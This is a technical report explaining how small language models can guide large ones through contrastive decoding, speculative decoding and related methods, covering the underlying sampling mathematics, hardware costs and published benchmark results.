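# How Small Language Models Guide Large Ones: Contrastive Decoding, Speculative Decoding and Weak-to-Strong Guidance

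## How does a language model choose the next word, and where can a second model intervene?

A large language model is a program that extends a text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers usually run one model at a time, but since about 2022 researchers have built several methods that combine the predictions of a large, capable model with those of a small one that needs less computation. Some of these methods save time, while others change what the large model writes. Because the small model is weaker, the methods also bear on the wider question of how far a weak model can improve a strong one.

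In this report, p stands for the large model's predictions and q for the small model's. *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023) uses these letters the other way round.

### From scores to a word

Language models work with tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A tokeniser splits text into tokens by a fixed rule. The vocabulary is the complete list of tokens that a model can output. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, while the later Llama 3.1 has 128,256 (Chordiya, *Lossless but Not Free*, 2026).

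To predict the next token, the model runs a forward pass, which means that the text so far goes through all of the model's layers once. Out come the logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the amount cancels out of the softmax fraction.

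Researchers often work with log-probabilities, the logarithms of these probabilities. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant that is the same for all tokens, so adding or subtracting two models' logits and then applying softmax gives the same result as doing so with their log-probabilities. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. Xiao and Zhu (2026) use this sum throughout the chapter on generation in *Foundations of Large Language Models*.

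A small example makes the rest easier to follow. Suppose that only four tokens, A, B, C and D, can come next, and that the two models assign them these probabilities (with natural logarithms alongside):

| Token | Large model, p | log p | Small model, q | log q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.75 | −0.29 |
| B | 0.30 | −1.20 | 0.14 | −1.97 |
| C | 0.16 | −1.83 | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| D | 0.04 | −3.22 | 0.01 | −4.61 |

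Both models rank the tokens in the same order, but the small model gives A three quarters of the probability, while the large model gives A half and divides the rest among the other three.

The program then uses these probabilities to choose a token. Under greedy choice, it always takes the most probable one, which here is A for both models. This is fast and repeatable, but Xiao and Zhu point out that it can miss the best continuation when that continuation starts with a less likely word. Under sampling, the program draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the large model would produce B about three times in ten.

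Temperature, written T, controls how random the draw is. The program divides every logit by T before the softmax. In the example, the large model's probabilities sharpen to about 0.68, 0.25, 0.07 and 0.004 at T = 0.5. At T = 2 they flatten: A falls to 0.38 and D rises to 0.11. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy choice.

Many systems also drop unlikely tokens before sampling, to avoid drawing from the long tail of tokens that make no sense in context. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen level. With a level of 0.9, nucleus sampling from the large model in the example would keep A, B and C, whose probabilities total 0.96, drop D, and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

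### Why writing is slow and checking is quick

After choosing a token, the program appends it to the text and runs the model again. The tenth token depends on the ninth, so the program can't compute the tenth until it has chosen the ninth. Jin (2026) notes in *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* that generating n tokens therefore takes n sequential passes, and that adding parallel hardware does not reduce that number.

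A language model can generate only one new token per pass, but if the tokens already exist, it can process them all at once and produce a next-token distribution at every position. Suppose someone proposes four tokens to follow a text. The large model can score all four in one pass, because it computes its probabilities for the first position, for the second position given the first proposed token, and so on. The same pass also produces a fifth distribution, for the token that would follow the fourth.

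This is useful because a pass over several tokens takes about as long as a pass over one. On every pass, the chip must move the model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training, from memory to its arithmetic units. For a single token, it uses each weight in only one multiplication and one addition, so it spends most of its time moving weights and very little calculating with them.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example of a model with 70 billion weights on Nvidia's A100 chip. The weights take up 140 gigabytes and the chip reads 2 terabytes a second, so each pass takes at least 70 milliseconds and the model produces about 14 tokens a second. The arithmetic uses 0.6% of the chip's computing capacity. The example is idealised, since 140 gigabytes don't fit on one A100 and in practice engineers split such a model over several, but it shows that reading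 the weights takes far longer than the arithmetic. This is still true of newer chips, though they read memory faster. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* reports that an H100 needs about 24 milliseconds to read its full 80 gigabytes of memory once.

Many tokens can share one reading of the weights before the arithmetic starts to slow the pass. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the limit for Google's TPU v5e chip. A pass over B tokens performs about 2B operations with each weight. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so the chip performs about B operations for every byte it moves. The TPU v5e can perform 240 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. Reading the weights therefore takes longer than the arithmetic when a pass covers fewer than about 240 tokens, and four or five tokens are far below that limit.

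Besides the weights, each pass reads a cache of intermediate results from the earlier text, and a model spread over several chips also has to send messages between them. Chen and colleagues found that neither takes much longer for a few tokens than for one. The cache for the earlier text is the same size either way, and the messages are so short that their time is mostly fixed delay.

Measurements broadly support this. On an Apple laptop, Chordiya timed a pass over five tokens at 42.3 milliseconds, 20% longer than the 35.2 milliseconds for one token. In *SimpleTool* (2026), a model writes eight short pieces of output in parallel. For models of up to 14 billion weights, the eight streams kept an average of 93% of the per-token efficiency of a single stream. It is therefore fair to say that a pass over a few tokens takes about as long as a pass over one, but this depends on conditions, three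 of which fail often enough to matter.

The software also affects how long a pass takes. Chordiya repeated the timing with llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, and a compressed model of 7 billion weights. A pass over five tokens took 164.9 milliseconds, nearly four times as long as an ordinary step. For small groups of tokens, the program read the weights again for each token. From nine tokens upwards, it switched to a routine that reads them once, and the time fell to about 141 milliseconds. These measurements come from one laptop and a single-author preprint, so the exact figures will not carry over to other machines. Still, the drop at nine tokens is good evidence that the repeated reading caused the slowdown.

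Traffic also matters, because the limit of 240 tokens covers everything in the pass, and a busy server handles many users' requests together. At five tokens per request, 48 simultaneous requests reach that limit. Beyond it, the chip has no spare computing capacity, and each extra token adds significant time. In *SMART* (2026), the checking time on heavily loaded hardware rises at an increasing rate as the number of drafted tokens grows. Even well below the limit, extra tokens can add some time. The timings in *Learning to Draft* (2026) for Vicuna-13B, an older open model, rise in steps as more tokens go into a pass.

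The last exception is the mixture-of-experts model. A dense model uses every weight for every token, whereas a mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. This saves work for a single token, but several tokens may need different experts, and the chip then has to fetch more weights. *Utility-Driven Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) states that extra tokens increase memory traffic in a mixture-of-experts model but leave it roughly unchanged in a dense one.

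Lan (2026), in *Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found that in three such models, a token shared on average between 36% and 49% of its experts with the token before it. That is far more overlap than chance would produce, but a second token still needs at least half as many new experts as the first did. Lan's figures for these models and a fourth imply that eight tokens together require roughly three to five times the expert weights of one. This estimate assumes that the software reads each expert only once per pass, which the three programs Lan examined did not do for short passes.

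The same divide appears in energy use. In *Only Accepted Tokens Count* (2026), a simple phrase-matching program proposed tokens for three models to check. With one request at a time, longer proposals saved more energy on the dense model, Google's gemma-4-31B-it. On the two mixture-of-experts models, proposals of every length increased energy use. So the claim that checking adds almost no overhead holds best for a dense model serving one user, and anyone relying on it elsewhere would need to measure the overhead first.

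### Why a suitable small model is usually at hand

To combine two models' predictions token by token, a program has to match each token's score from one model with that token's score from the other. This is simple only if both models have the same vocabulary. For example, TinyLlama, a small open model, uses Llama 2's 32,000-token vocabulary, so it cannot be combined directly with Llama 3.1, which has a different one.

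Developers have largely removed this difficulty, though not necessarily on purpose, because they tend to release models in families whose different sizes share a tokeniser and are trained on similar data. Chordiya used the half-billion-weight model from Qwen2.5, a 2024 family, alongside the 1.5, 3 and 7 billion versions, which share its tokeniser. For a larger pair, Chordiya suggests Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are compatible despite coming from successive releases.

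A developer can also train a small model specifically to work with a large one. Chen and colleagues at DeepMind did this for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights. They trained a model of 4 billion weights with Chinchilla's tokeniser and dataset, and gave it only eight layers, which made it fast. It took 1.8 milliseconds per token, against 14.1 for Chinchilla. They also said it was practical to use a smaller version of the same model, because whoever trained the large one already has the tools to train the small one.

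Similar training data matters for a different reason than the shared tokeniser does. Two models trained on the same kind of text will often rank the next tokens alike, as the two in the example do, so any differences in their rankings are more likely to come from model size than from training data.

### Five roles for the small model

The process described so far leaves several openings for a second model. A program can change the large model's logits before the softmax, or propose tokens and let the large model check them. It can wait until the large model has written several passages and then choose among them. Or it can act earlier, while the large model is still in training. A small model can take part in any of these ways, in one of five roles:

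- In contrastive decoding, it is a negative reference, whose log-probabilities the program subtracts from the large model's, so that tokens which the large model favours more than the small one move up.
- In speculative decoding, it is a drafter, which proposes several tokens for the large model to check in one pass.
- In proxy-tuning, it is the carrier of a fine-tuning change: developers give a small model some further training, and the program adds the resulting shift in its logits to the logits of a large model that never had that training.
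- As a scorer, it rates candidate passages that the large model has written, and the program keeps the one with the best rating.
- As a teacher, it supplies the labels or answers on which developers then train the large model, and this is the only role of the five that changes the large model's weights.

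## How can subtracting a small model's predictions improve a large model?

Language models of all sizes tend to repeat themselves, drift off the subject or contradict what they wrote earlier, but small models do so more often than large ones. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to choose tokens, without any extra training of either model. The method raises a token's score when the large model gives it a higher probability than the small model does, and lowers the score when the small model's probability is higher.

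Li and colleagues illustrate this with a text that has already mentioned Hawaii and Honolulu. The large model, which they call the expert, gives both words a high probability, so always choosing the most probable word would repeat them. It gives the correct continuation, the year 1961, a probability of only 0.1. The small model, or amateur, gives 1961 a much lower probability, so subtracting its prediction leaves 1961 with the highest score.

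### The objective and the plausibility threshold

For a whole continuation, the program looks for the text that maximises

log p(text) − log q(text)

Both terms are sums over tokens, so each token contributes log p − log q, or log(p/q). A token scores above zero if the large model gives it more probability than the small model does, and below zero if the small model gives it more.

Li and colleagues tested on Wikipedia passages whether this score ranks good text above bad. The large model alone gave repetitive text an average log-probability of −0.79 per token and human-written text −3.20, so searching for the most probable text leads to repetition. The contrastive score reversed the order, averaging 0.62 per token for human text and 0.21 for repetitive text. Text sampled from the large model scored 0.59, almost as high as human text, so the score separates human writing from repetition much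 better than from ordinary samples.

Small models also get much right, including most grammar, so penalising everything they predict would penalise correct text too. Used alone, the objective fails in two situations.

Subtracting the small model's predictions can give nonsense tokens high scores. In the Hawaii text, the large model gives the token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion, and the small model gives it 8 in 100 trillion. Both probabilities are practically zero, but the large model's is roughly 40,000 times the small model's, so the token gets a contrast score of 10.6, the highest of all and far above the score for "1961".

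Subtracting the small model's predictions can also penalize obviously correct tokens. The tokeniser splits the word "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so the contrast is only 0.0006. Any wrong token that the large model rates as slightly less unlikely than the small model does will score higher.

The plausibility threshold prevents both failures. Before computing any contrast, the program looks at the large model's probabilities alone and keeps a token x only if

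p(x) ≥ α × (the highest probability in p)

Li and colleagues set α to 0.1, so a token needs at least a tenth of the top token's probability to remain a candidate. "NetMessage" is far below this threshold. After "unic", another token would need a probability of about 0.099 to compete with "orn", but all the other tokens together have only about 0.01, so "orn" is chosen regardless of its contrast. The top token is the only candidate whenever it has more than about 91% of the probability, because all the others combined then have less than a tenth of its probability. The contrast can only change the choice when the large model spreads its probability over several tokens.

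The method depends heavily on this filter. When Li and colleagues removed it, the output became unreadable. Its score on MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of human-written ones on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

There are too many possible continuations to compare them all and find the one with the highest total contrast, so the program scores one token at a time and uses beam search, which keeps the five best partial texts at each step and extends all of them. Turning the contrast scores into probabilities and sampling from them gave somewhat worse text, with a MAUVE score of 0.85.

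### A version with adjustable strength

Under the 2022 rule, the large model's own probability matters only for getting past the threshold. After that, a token with 11% of the top token's probability competes on equal terms with the top token itself, and only the ratio p/q decides between them. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, introduced a gentler version. For every token that passes the threshold, the program computes

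new logit = (1 + β) × (large model's logit) − β × (small model's logit)

and it sets the logit of every other token to minus infinity, which gives that token a probability of zero. The contrast strength β controls how far the small model's prediction counts. O'Brien and Lewis point out that the formula has the same form as that of DExperts, an earlier method for steering a model away from unwanted text.

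A few lines of algebra show what the formula does to the probabilities. Since softmax gives the same result for log-probabilities as for logits, the new logit can be written as

(1 + β) log p − β log q

Softmax exponentiates this, which gives

p^(1+β) × q^(−β) = p × (p/q)^β

and then divides by the total over the remaining tokens, so that the probabilities sum to one. In other words, the program starts from the large model's own probability and multiplies it by a correction. The correction is greater than one for tokens that the large model favours more than the small model does, and smaller than one for tokens that the small model favours more.

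When β = 0, the result is the large model's distribution without the tokens below the threshold. As β grows, the ratio p/q has more influence, and in the limit the program picks the candidate with the highest ratio, as in the 2022 method. Multiplying the large model's logits by 1 + β keeps the overall scale of the logits roughly constant, so users can adjust the contrast strength and the sampling temperature separately.

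In the four-token example from the previous section, the large model's highest probability is 0.50, for A. With α = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.05, and D, at 0.04, falls just below it. The table uses β = 0.5, which multiplies each probability by the square root of p/q.

| Token | p | q | p/q | p × (p/q)^0.5 | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.408 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.14 | 2.14 | 0.439 | 0.42 |
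| C | 0.16 | 0.10 | 1.60 | 0.202 | 0.19 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.01 | 4.00 | below the threshold | 0 |

The top choice moves from A to B, although both models on their own rank A first. The small model gives A more probability than the large model does, which lowers A's score. D has the highest ratio of the four, so the 2022 rule without a threshold would choose it, even though the large model gives it a probability of only 4%.

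The result also depends on β. At β = 0.25, A still scores higher than B, 0.45 to 0.36. B overtakes A at about β = 0.44, and at β = 1 B leads 0.52 to 0.27. The formula can't show which token is better. That depends on whether the difference between the two models reflects the large model's greater ability, which only experiments can determine.

### Early tests on open-ended text

In their 2022 experiments, Li and colleagues used models far weaker than today's. The large models were GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion weights, and two models from Meta's OPT family, with 6.7 and 13 billion. The small models were the smallest in each family, with 100 million weights for GPT-2 and 125 million for OPT. The models received the first 32 words of a news article, a Wikipedia article or a story and continued it for 256 tokens.

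Contrastive decoding had the best scores in all three domains for MAUVE and for coherence, which Li and colleagues measured as the similarity in meaning between the prompt and the continuation. Coherence improved the most. On stories with the 13-billion-weight OPT model, it rose from 0.48 with nucleus sampling to 0.62, while MAUVE rose from 0.91 to 0.94, but a diversity score that penalises repeated phrases fell from 0.93 to 0.89. Greedy choice was far more repetitive, with a diversity score of 0.02.

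Automatic scores like these are easy to satisfy in unhelpful ways. A text that repeats its first sentence for ever stays perfectly on topic, for example, and greedy choice did indeed get good coherence scores. The human judgements are therefore more informative. Li and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of continuations and asked which was more coherent. Against nucleus sampling, the results were as follows:

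| Large model | Domain | Preferred contrastive decoding | No difference | Preferred nucleus sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Wikipedia | 71.4% | 8.3% | 20.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | News | 70.8% | 4.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | Stories | 63.6% | 4.5% | 31.8% |
| OPT-13B | Wikipedia | 55.6% | 20.2% | 24.2% |
| OPT-13B | News | 58.5% | 22.1% | 19.5% |
| OPT-13B | Stories | 61.6% | 10.1% | 28.3% |

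On average, the crowdworkers chose contrastive decoding over nucleus sampling 2.6 times as often for coherence, but only 1.4 times as often for fluency. On the GPT-2 XL stories, they found nucleus sampling more fluent, by 49.0% to 40.4%. This suggests that contrastive decoding kept these models on topic much better than sampling did, but did not improve individual sentences much.

Li and colleagues tried different pairs of GPT-2 models and found that the text improved as the gap in size grew, with the best results from pairing the largest model with the smallest. Using the same model in both roles gave no useful contrast, and the output was highly repetitive. But the small model could also be too weak. Subtracting a trigram model, which predicts each word from counts of three-word sequences, lowered the MAUVE score to 0.73. A trigram model makes so many mistakes that they are a poor guide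 to the large model's mistakes.

In the main experiments, the small model was also restricted to seeing only the last token of the prompt, while the large model saw all of it. This restriction makes the small model worse at staying on topic, so subtracting its predictions favors on-topic text more strongly. The restriction made little difference in a direct comparison, where graders preferred the version with it on coherence by 42.4% to 40.4%.

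The method did not work for summarisation. Li and colleagues subtracted a small summarisation model and got summaries that overlapped less with the reference summaries than those from ordinary beam search. They suggest that the most probable summaries are already good under both models, so moving away from them would gain little.

### The dispute with contrastive search

Contrastive decoding is easily confused with contrastive search, a rival method that uses one model instead of two. Contrastive search takes the few most probable next tokens and penalizes any whose internal representation in the model closely resembles that of a token already in the text. This discourages repetition.

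*An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (Su and Xu, 2022) compared the two methods on GPT-2 XL in the same three domains. Four native speakers read pairs of texts generated from 150 prompts and judged which was more likely to have been written by a human. They preferred contrastive search to contrastive decoding by 68.5% to 29.5% on news, 65.0% to 33.0% on Wikipedia and 67.0% to 32.0% on stories. In one published example, contrastive decoding continued a passage about the Korean War by repeating "company" until the text ended, so the threshold evidently does not rule out repetition.

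Neither method won on every automatic metric. Contrastive decoding clearly won on MAUVE, for instance by 91.5 to 78.0 (out of 100) on Wikipedia. Su and Xu conclude from this that MAUVE does not track human preferences. Contrastive search won on coherence, although it had lost to contrastive decoding on that metric in every domain in the 2022 experiments.

The teams disagree about coherence mostly because they measured it differently. Su and Xu used the average log-probability that another language model gives to the continuation, which favours predictable text. Greedy choice, the most repetitive method in their study, got the best coherence score, so a high score on this measure is weak evidence of coherence. Li and colleagues used similarity in meaning, which also rewards repetition, though less strongly.

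The human preferences are harder to dismiss, but they don't contradict all of the original result. Li and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare contrastive decoding with nucleus and typical sampling, never with contrastive search, and Su and Xu quote those earlier results. The two findings can both be right, with people preferring contrastive decoding to sampling and contrastive search to contrastive decoding. The comparison does undermine the idea that a second model was necessary, because for this one large model, human readers preferred contrastive search, whose penalty needs no small model.

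There are also reasons to be cautious about the study. It is small, and Su co-invented contrastive search. The two researchers reran contrastive search with their own settings because they could not reproduce the figures Li and colleagues had reported. For contrastive decoding, they used the texts its inventors had released. An independent comparison with several large models would have been more convincing.

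### Tests on reasoning

Open-ended writing has no right answer, so the dispute depends so much on the choice of measure. Mathematics problems don't have this difficulty. O'Brien and Lewis applied their adjustable version to the first generation of Meta's LLaMA models, released in 2023, with up to 65 billion weights. The small model had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on the same data. None of these models had instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests.

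The main test was GSM8K, a collection of word problems at grade-school level. The prompt contained eight worked examples with the reasoning written out, known as chain-of-thought prompting, and the program chose tokens greedily. The percentage of correct answers depended on β in this way:

| Large model | β = 0 (no contrast) | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 10.7 | 11.5 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
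| LLaMA-13B | 17.0 | 21.0 | 22.9 | 20.4 |
| LLaMA-30B | 35.2 | 40.0 | 43.4 | 42.0 |
| LLaMA-65B | 51.0 | 57.7 | 56.8 | 44.6 |

A moderate contrast helped at every model size. The 65-billion-parameter model gained 6.7 points at β = 0.25, but at β = 1 it did worse than with no contrast. O'Brien and Lewis observed that a strong contrast hurts most when the two models are far apart in size. This fits the table, where the other three models did not fall below their no-contrast scores.

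They also note that 57.7 beats Meta's newer LLaMA 2 (56.8) and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (57.1). This claim is weaker than it looks, because 57.7 is the best score from several settings on the same test. At β = 0.5, their default elsewhere, LLaMA-65B scored 56.8, the same as LLaMA 2 and slightly below GPT-3.5. The improvement over the same model without contrast is much better supported, because it appears in four models and at more than one setting.

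The contrast also improved majority voting, where the program samples 20 solutions and takes the most common answer. Voting raised LLaMA-65B's score to 68.0 without contrast and 74.0 with it. To test whether the threshold alone explained this gain, O'Brien and Lewis kept the threshold and set β to zero. This helped with a single sampled solution, since it removed unlikely tokens, but the benefit disappeared as the number of solutions grew. The subtraction must therefore have produced most of the gain in voting.

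#### Where it did not help

Results on other mathematics tests were more mixed. With contrast, LLaMA-65B gained 4.7 points on ASDiv and 3.6 on AQuA but lost 1.3 on SVAMP, all three of which are sets of word problems. It also lost 0.3 points on the much harder MATH, where it solved only about one problem in ten with or without contrast. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, contrast lowered the 30-billion-parameter model's score by 3.6 points and the 65-billion-parameter model's by 0.4.

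Factual recall got slightly worse, with scores falling from 72.2 to 69.9 on TriviaQA and from 60.0 to 57.8 on OpenBookQA. O'Brien and Lewis read a sample of the TriviaQA answers that the automatic scoring had rejected and found that about half were correct. After correcting for this, they still found a gap of about two points.

Contrastive decoding did not improve bare arithmetic either. On a test of only subtractions and multiplications, LLaMA-65B got 58.4% right without it and 57.6% with it, and the smaller models also lost a little, so the gain on word problems cannot come from better calculation. The method also gave no consistent improvement on word problems when the examples in the prompt contained only answers, without the reasoning. It therefore helped only when the model wrote out its steps, and did not make the model more accurate in general.

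#### Which small model to subtract

When O'Brien and Lewis replaced the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a fully trained LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-65B's score on GSM8K dropped to 49.9, below the 51.0 it reached on its own. They also tried copies of LLaMA-7B from early in its training, and one that had completed only a tenth of the training run gave 57.0, as good as the much smaller model. The result depended on how capable the subtracted model was, and its size was only a rough guide to that.

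O'Brien and Lewis tried replacing the weak model with the large model itself, prompted with worked examples that contained mistakes. Subtracting these predictions worked less well than subtracting a weak model's, and raised LLaMA-65B's score only from 51.0 to 52.0. The faulty examples did not weaken the model enough, since it still solved 41.3% of the problems with them.

#### What it costs

Contrastive decoding requires little extra computation. Running a model with 1.5 billion weights alongside one with 65 billion adds about 2.3%, and O'Brien and Lewis put the total increase at 3.25% because the method also made answers slightly longer. Majority voting over 20 solutions takes about 20 times as much computation as generating one.

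But the extra time can be much greater. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting*, timed a Llama model with 8 billion weights alongside one with 1 billion on an Nvidia H200 chip. The small model had about an eighth of the weights but took 3.8 milliseconds per step, more than half of the large model's 7.0. The large model produced text about 30% faster without contrast. The 3.25% is a fair estimate of the extra arithmetic for a pair that differs greatly in size, but the extra wait for the user may be much longer.

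### What is known about current models

O'Brien and Lewis left open whether the method would help larger instruction-tuned models. Their only evidence on tuned models was a short test with Google's FLAN-T5, where subtracting an 80-million-parameter model's predictions raised an 11-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 16.4% to 17.4%. Three years later, the question is still largely open, since few studies from 2025 or 2026 subtract a separate small model's predictions from those of a current instruction-tuned or reasoning model and report whether its answers improve.

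Liu and colleagues come closest. They ran contrastive decoding with tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, including a test that subtracted an 8-billion-parameter model's predictions from those of Llama-3.3-70B. They wanted to make the method faster, and most of their results are about speed. They also measured accuracy for the 8-billion Llama model on 1,000 questions each from GSM8K and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, at contrast strengths from 0 to 1. They did this to confirm that their fast version gives the same results as the slow one, and they do not claim that contrast made the large model more accurate. To keep the comparison simple, they left out the plausibility threshold, so they did not test the complete method. Leaving it out is less risky than it would be under the 2022 rule, because the large model's own probability still counts in the adjustable formula.

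A measurement by Liu and colleagues suggests how much the contrast can change predictions in such models. At each position in the text, they took the token that contrastive decoding would choose and recorded the absolute value of log(p/q). It was below 0.25 at 64.4% of positions, so the two models' probabilities for that token differed by less than about 28%. At β = 0.5, a difference of that size changes the token's weight by at most 13% before rescaling. The value was 1 or more at only 18.9% of positions, where the probabilities differed by a factor of at least 2.7.

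So at most positions the small model has little effect on which token is chosen. The figures combine several pairs of models, one of which is a tuned 8-billion-parameter model and its untuned version, so they don't measure large-minus-small subtraction alone. The effect on the final answer could still be large, since a few changed tokens can send a chain of reasoning in a different direction. But any improvement would have to come from a minority of the tokens.

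Pairs of current models may also be less suitable than those of 2023. *LightReasoner* (2025) criticizes contrastive decoding for running two models at every step and for needing a large gap in ability between them. The models in the Llama-3.3-70B pair differ in size by a factor of about nine. So did LLaMA-65B and LLaMA-7B, and subtracting LLaMA-7B's predictions lowered LLaMA-65B's score. Size is only a rough guide to ability, so the newer pair may still work, but this is a reason to test it before assuming that the old gains carry over. *LightReasoner* itself uses the contrast during training, so it doesn't need a second model at run time.

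Much of the other recent work subtracts something other than a single small model's predictions. *Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation* (2025) uses several small models at once, on the grounds that one cannot represent every kind of failure, and reports more fluent and coherent news, encyclopedic and narrative text than the original method. *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026) tests contrast on current reasoning models, including Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights, but contrasts each model with itself. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) subtracts a model's predictions before instruction tuning from its predictions afterward, then uses the resulting text to train other models. None of these papers shows whether subtracting an ordinary small model's predictions would improve a current large model.

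The threshold has also drawn criticism. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted Qwen2.5 models to rewrite hateful passages in neutral language while keeping the meaning. They trained a model with half a billion weights on hateful text to provide the predictions to subtract. They say standard contrastive decoding removed too many useful tokens for this task and could produce incoherent output. They replaced it with a rule that lowers the scores of only the tokens that the hateful model favours most strongly. Because the new rule changes both the size of the penalty and the set of candidates, it is unclear how much of the trouble came from the threshold. The task also differs from the original one, open-ended continuation, because a rewrite has to stay close to a given text.

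The clearest recent result with a separate small model comes from *DoubtLess* (Luo and Chen, 2026), which aims to shorten the long chain of thought that reasoning models write before they answer. These models often keep checking a result they have already reached. *DoubtLess* runs Qwen3-0.6B twice on the text that Qwen3-32B has written so far, once with an instruction to go straight to the answer and once with an instruction to double-check every step. It subtracts the second set of logits from the first, multiplies the difference by 5 and adds it to the large model's logits. The subtraction is therefore between two runs of the small model, not between the large model and the small one. Much as with the plausibility threshold, the large model's probabilities determine which tokens remain candidates.

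Over seven tests of mathematics, science and programming, this removed 31% of the tokens in the chain of thought. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points from 70.8%, which Luo and Chen regard as unchanged. Results varied by test. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, tokens fell by 46% and accuracy by 2.4 points, while on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, tokens fell by 29% with no loss of accuracy. A model with about one fiftieth of the weights can evidently still steer a current reasoning model through its logits. But it made the reasoning shorter without making it more accurate, and both sides of the subtraction came from the small model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the difference between a large and a small model's predictions can still be used to improve answers.

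## Why does the contrast help, and when does it mislead?

Contrastive decoding improved stories and results on most word problems but made factual recall slightly worse, so an explanation of why it works should also predict where it fails. Li and colleagues offered two explanations in 2022. A later team proposed a more exact one, with predictions that can be tested against measured results.

### Failures that both models share

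The simplest explanation, which also motivated the method, is that the two models share the same failures, but the small model's are worse. Even when both give a repeated word the highest probability, the large model often gives good alternatives more probability than the small model does, so the subtraction lowers the repeated word's score relative to theirs.

Li and colleagues give some evidence that larger models repeat themselves less, but still do it. When the models always chose the most probable token, 71% of the four-word sequences from GPT-2 XL were repeats, against 40% for GPT-3 Davinci, a much larger OpenAI model. Text sampled from these two models scored almost the same for coherence, at 0.56 and 0.57, while contrastive decoding with GPT-2 XL scored 0.69.

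Li and colleagues attribute part of that gain in coherence to the search procedure, which avoids the unlucky draws that take sampled text off topic, and another part to hiding most of the prompt from the small model. The difference in size between the models explains only the rest, and they did not measure how much that is.

On word problems, the shared failure may be copying from the question. O'Brien and Lewis compared about 26,000 sampled GSM8K solutions written with contrast to the same number written without it, and found less copying with contrast. The two sets of solutions were almost equally long and followed the format of the worked examples equally often, so neither length nor format explains the higher scores. They also read answers to 100 problems and found that, with contrast, missing steps fell from 22 to 20 and misunderstandings from 24 to 21, while arithmetic errors rose from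 4 to 8. These differences are too small to prove much, but the extra arithmetic errors are consistent with the lack of improvement on bare arithmetic.

This explanation also implies that contrast can't help where the two models are equally good or equally bad. O'Brien and Lewis suggest this is why contrast didn't improve results on MATH, whose problems were too hard even for the large model.

### A speaker and a less informed listener

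Li and colleagues' other explanation comes from pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. A cooperative speaker tries to say things that are true, relevant and new to the listener. The explanation compares the large model to a knowledgeable speaker and the small model to a less informed listener. The large model's probabilities and the plausibility threshold keep the text fluent and relevant, and the subtraction removes what the listener could have predicted.

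Changing the small model shows how contrastive decoding relates to some older methods. If the small model gives every token the same probability, the subtraction has no effect and the program just follows the large model. Replacing the small model with a table of word-sequence counts from the text so far discourages repeated phrases. If the same model fills both roles but is given less of the conversation in one, the result is a method some dialogue systems use to avoid bland replies.

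This explanation of why the text improves is more an interpretation than a mechanism, because it doesn't determine how much to subtract or when. But it does suggest that the contrast can mislead when a question has a well-known answer, because the reader wants that answer even if the small model could have predicted it.

### Extrapolating to a larger model

*Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the method estimates what an even larger model would predict. Suppose a token's logit is 2.0 in a model with 1 billion weights and 3.0 in one with 10 billion. If the logit rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in size, it should be 4.0 in a model with 100 billion weights. Contrastive decoding with β = 1 gives the same number, since 2 × 3.0 − 1 × 2.0 = 4.0.

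The general case takes a few lines of algebra. Assume that for each token the logit z is linear in the logarithm of model size s:

z(s) = a + b log s

The numbers a and b differ from token to token but stay the same across sizes. Putting both models into the adjustable formula gives

(1 + β) z(s_large) − β z(s_small)

= (1 + β)(a + b log s_large) − β(a + b log s_small)

= a + b [log s_large + β (log s_large − log s_small)]

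= a + b log [s_large × (s_large / s_small)^β]

Under the assumption, the last line is the logit of a model of size s_large × (s_large / s_small)^β. This size is the same for every token, so the combined logits are those of a single hypothetical model. On a logarithmic scale, its size exceeds the large model's by β times the difference between the large and small models' sizes.

LLaMA-65B has about 43 times as many weights as a small model with 1.5 billion. At β = 0.5, the hypothetical model has 65 billion × √43.3 weights, or about 428 billion. This figure follows from the assumption, and nobody has shown that the combination performs like a model of that size.

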